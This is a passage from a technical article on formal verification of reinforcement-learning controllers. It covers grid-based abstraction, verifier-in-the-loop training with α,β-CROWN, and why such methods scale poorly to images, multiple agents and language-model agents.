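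The paper's text describes checking a set of interval combinations for each image, but the published algorithm returns only one. The results also suggest that AbsCert checks only one. Its verified error equals its ordinary error, so every correctly classified image counts as robust, and on CIFAR-10 the error hardly changes when ε grows eightfold. The competing methods' certificates cover all changes up to ε, so their results are not directly comparable with AbsCert's. On MNIST the real robustness may still be high, because most pixels are almost black or almost white and therefore far from an interval border in the middle of the range. The experiments show that large networks can learn to classify well from intervals, but not that a grid makes a sound proof possible for inputs with thousands of dimensions.

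### Training for verifiability without a grid

Training can also make a network easy to verify without boxes that restrict its actions. In *Verified Safe Reinforcement Learning for Neural Network Dynamic Models*, Wu, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2024) train an ordinary network and use the verifier's output as part of the training signal. They also represent the dynamics with a small ReLU network. Chaining the controller and the dynamics k times gives one deep network that maps a starting state to the state k steps later. An existing tool, α,β-CROWN, computes a box that encloses the possible outputs of this network.

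The computed box depends smoothly enough on the controller's weights for training to adjust them. If the system must keep a variable x out of the range from a to b, and the verifier has bounded x between l and u, the penalty is

max(u − a, 0) · max(b − l, 0).

If the obstacle lies between 0.6 and 0.7 and the computed bounds are 0.2 and 0.65, the penalty is 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.025. Training can lower the penalty by steering the system away from the obstacle or by making the network easier to bound. The penalty reaches zero when the upper bound u drops to 0.6.

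Bounds for many steps are loose at first, so training begins with one step and gradually adds more. The program stores regions that came close to violating safety and keeps training on them, so that progress at step 30 does not undo safety at step 10. To save time and memory, it also reuses the box computed for an earlier step as the start of the next calculation. In the lane-following task, this cut the time for 20 rounds of training with a 20-step horizon from 186 to 25 seconds.

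A single network often failed the check from some starting states. When this happens, Wu and colleagues group the starting regions that failed, retrain a copy of the controller for each group, and repeat until every region has a verified controller. Before each run, the system selects the controller for that run's starting state. In the 12-variable task, a single controller covered 74.7% of the regions.

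| Task | Variables | Steps proved | Best of five rivals | Controllers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lane following | 3 | 80 | 8 | 1 |
| Car among moving obstacles | 4 | 50 | 13 | 2 |
| Quadrotor in a vertical plane, fixed obstacles | 6 | 50 | 14 | 4 |
| Quadrotor in a vertical plane, moving obstacles | 6 | 50 | 8 | 2 |
| Quadrotor in space, fixed obstacles | 12 | 15 | 4 | More than one |

The last result has the same number of variables and steps as LinCon's quadrotor proof, but a much larger starting region. The three positions start in intervals 1.0, 0.2 and 0.2 wide, and the other nine variables in intervals 0.1 wide. The quadrotor also has to avoid five obstacles. But each step lasts only 0.02 seconds, so the proof covers 0.3 seconds of flight, while a full episode lasts 500 steps, or ten seconds. Wu and colleagues also tested full episodes from 10 million sampled starting states and found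 no failures, though this doesn't prove that none exist.

The number of dimensions still affects Wu and colleagues' verifier, because it divides the starting region to tighten the bounds. Cutting all 12 variables into pieces 0.00625 wide, the precision limit for this task, would produce about 10¹⁶ pieces, compared with about 160,000 if only the three positions were cut that finely. They therefore split mainly the variables that appear in the safety constraints, and α,β-CROWN bounds the network over the full range of the others.

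Grid-free training can also reduce performance. In lane following, its average reward was 214, compared with 326 to 383 for the five rival methods. In the other four tasks, its rewards were close to theirs. None of the rival methods trains for formal proofs or uses a grid, so the experiment shows the value of training against a verifier, but not whether using grid boxes would give better or worse results.

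The proofs apply to the ReLU model of the dynamics, whose two hidden layers have only 6 to 16 neurons each. A proof about a real quadrotor would have to account for the difference between this model and the aircraft. Wu and colleagues name the limited horizon as a key weakness compared with proofs of invariance, which show that the system never leaves a safe set.

Verification after training is also usually tested on small tasks. In their 2026 survey, Marzari and colleagues compare tools on an aircraft collision-avoidance system, a simple aircraft rejoining a formation, CartPole and a lunar lander, testing only single decisions under sensor noise. Only three of the methods in their overview cover more than one step, and two of those give probabilistic guarantees. Multi-step verification has no standard benchmark. They also cover work from 2024 and 2025 on learned safety certificates, which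 can guarantee safety over long horizons. But a verifier has to prove that the certificate is valid throughout the relevant states, which is subject to the same difficulty of scale.

### What the method has to know

Box-based methods assume that a short list of numbers describes the state, that the dynamics are known, and that the required property is a condition on those numbers. The mountain car task meets all three assumptions.

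If a controller works directly from a camera, none of the three conditions holds. A small 84-by-84-pixel greyscale image has 7,056 values, too many for a grid. No simple equation gives the next image, which depends on the action, the scene, the lighting and the camera. A collision is also hard to define as a condition on pixel values.

A single image does not show how fast an object is moving, so the controller may need a memory of earlier images. Marzari and colleagues explain that the action then depends on a hidden state inside the network. If this hidden state is divided into finitely many parts, the number of abstract states grows exponentially with its dimension. Many of these abstract states may never occur in practice, and existing methods cannot reliably identify which ones do.

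Researchers have verified simpler properties of networks that play video games. In *Deep Binary Reinforcement Learning for Scalable Verification*, Lazarus and Kochenderfer (2022) train networks to play Atari games and restrict most of the networks' parameters to two values, which makes the networks easier to analyse. They then verify robustness properties, which describe how a network responds to small changes in its input. Verifying these properties doesn't require a model of how the game continues.

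A designer could also add a second network before the controller to estimate position and velocity from the image, then lay the grid over these estimates. The 2021 method could widen each successor rectangle by the largest estimation error. But the proof would hold only if the estimate stayed within this error for every possible image, and proving that brings back the original problem.

When several agents interact, the property is often still easy to state, for example as a minimum distance between two robots, but each agent adds variables. At ten intervals per dimension, two robots with four variables each need 10⁸ boxes, and three need 10¹². The dynamics are fully specified only if every agent's policy is known. The platoon meets this condition because one controller drives all four cars. If another vehicle has a human driver, the verifier must allow for every action the driver might take,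 which enlarges the reachable set at each step.

Checking each agent separately would avoid the joint grid. Marzari and colleagues define a team of cooperating agents as failing if any one agent can take an unsafe action, so the checks can run in parallel. They leave open when such checks guarantee the whole team's safety. For example, two robots may each be safe next to a stationary partner and still collide when both move.

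Language-model agents fail the conditions most clearly. Their input is text of variable length, split into units called tokens. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible inputs of 100 tokens. A grid cannot usefully group these inputs, because tokens with neighbouring numbers may have unrelated meanings, which leaves no reason to give them the same action. The state also includes files, websites and people, whose responses follow no known equations. A filter can enforce a precise rule, such as never running a certain command, without any proof about the model. Other properties, such as never misleading a user, have no definition in terms of a few measurable variables.

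Black-box verification would solve only a small part of this problem. According to Marzari and colleagues, Transformers, the architecture behind most language models, are hard to verify partly because their internal operations do not fit the piecewise-linear form that many verifiers assume. A black-box method does not have to analyse these operations because it only queries the network. But Transformers also base their output on a history of variable length, which a fixed grid over a few variables cannot represent.

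### Evidence of practical use

Huawei has supported this research since its early years. One of the five people who wrote the Trainify paper (Jin and colleagues) worked at Huawei International in Singapore, and the company helped fund BBReach, LinCon and the image classification work. Despite this industrial interest, none of these papers reports use in a product. The control experiments with Trainify, BBReach and LinCon all ran in simulation, so they provide no evidence about sensor faults, delays or differences between the equations and a real machine.

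Lili Tian, Dehui Du and colleagues (2025) also cite Trainify in an article on automated driving in the Chinese *Journal of Software*. They group states by how their values change across time and space, build a smaller Markov decision process from the groups, and adjust it to reduce the differences between each group and its original states. They tested the approach on lane keeping, adaptive cruise control and crossing an intersection, using the model checker PRISM. These tasks are closer to a practical application than the mountain car, but the article proposes its own abstraction method and does not deploy Trainify.
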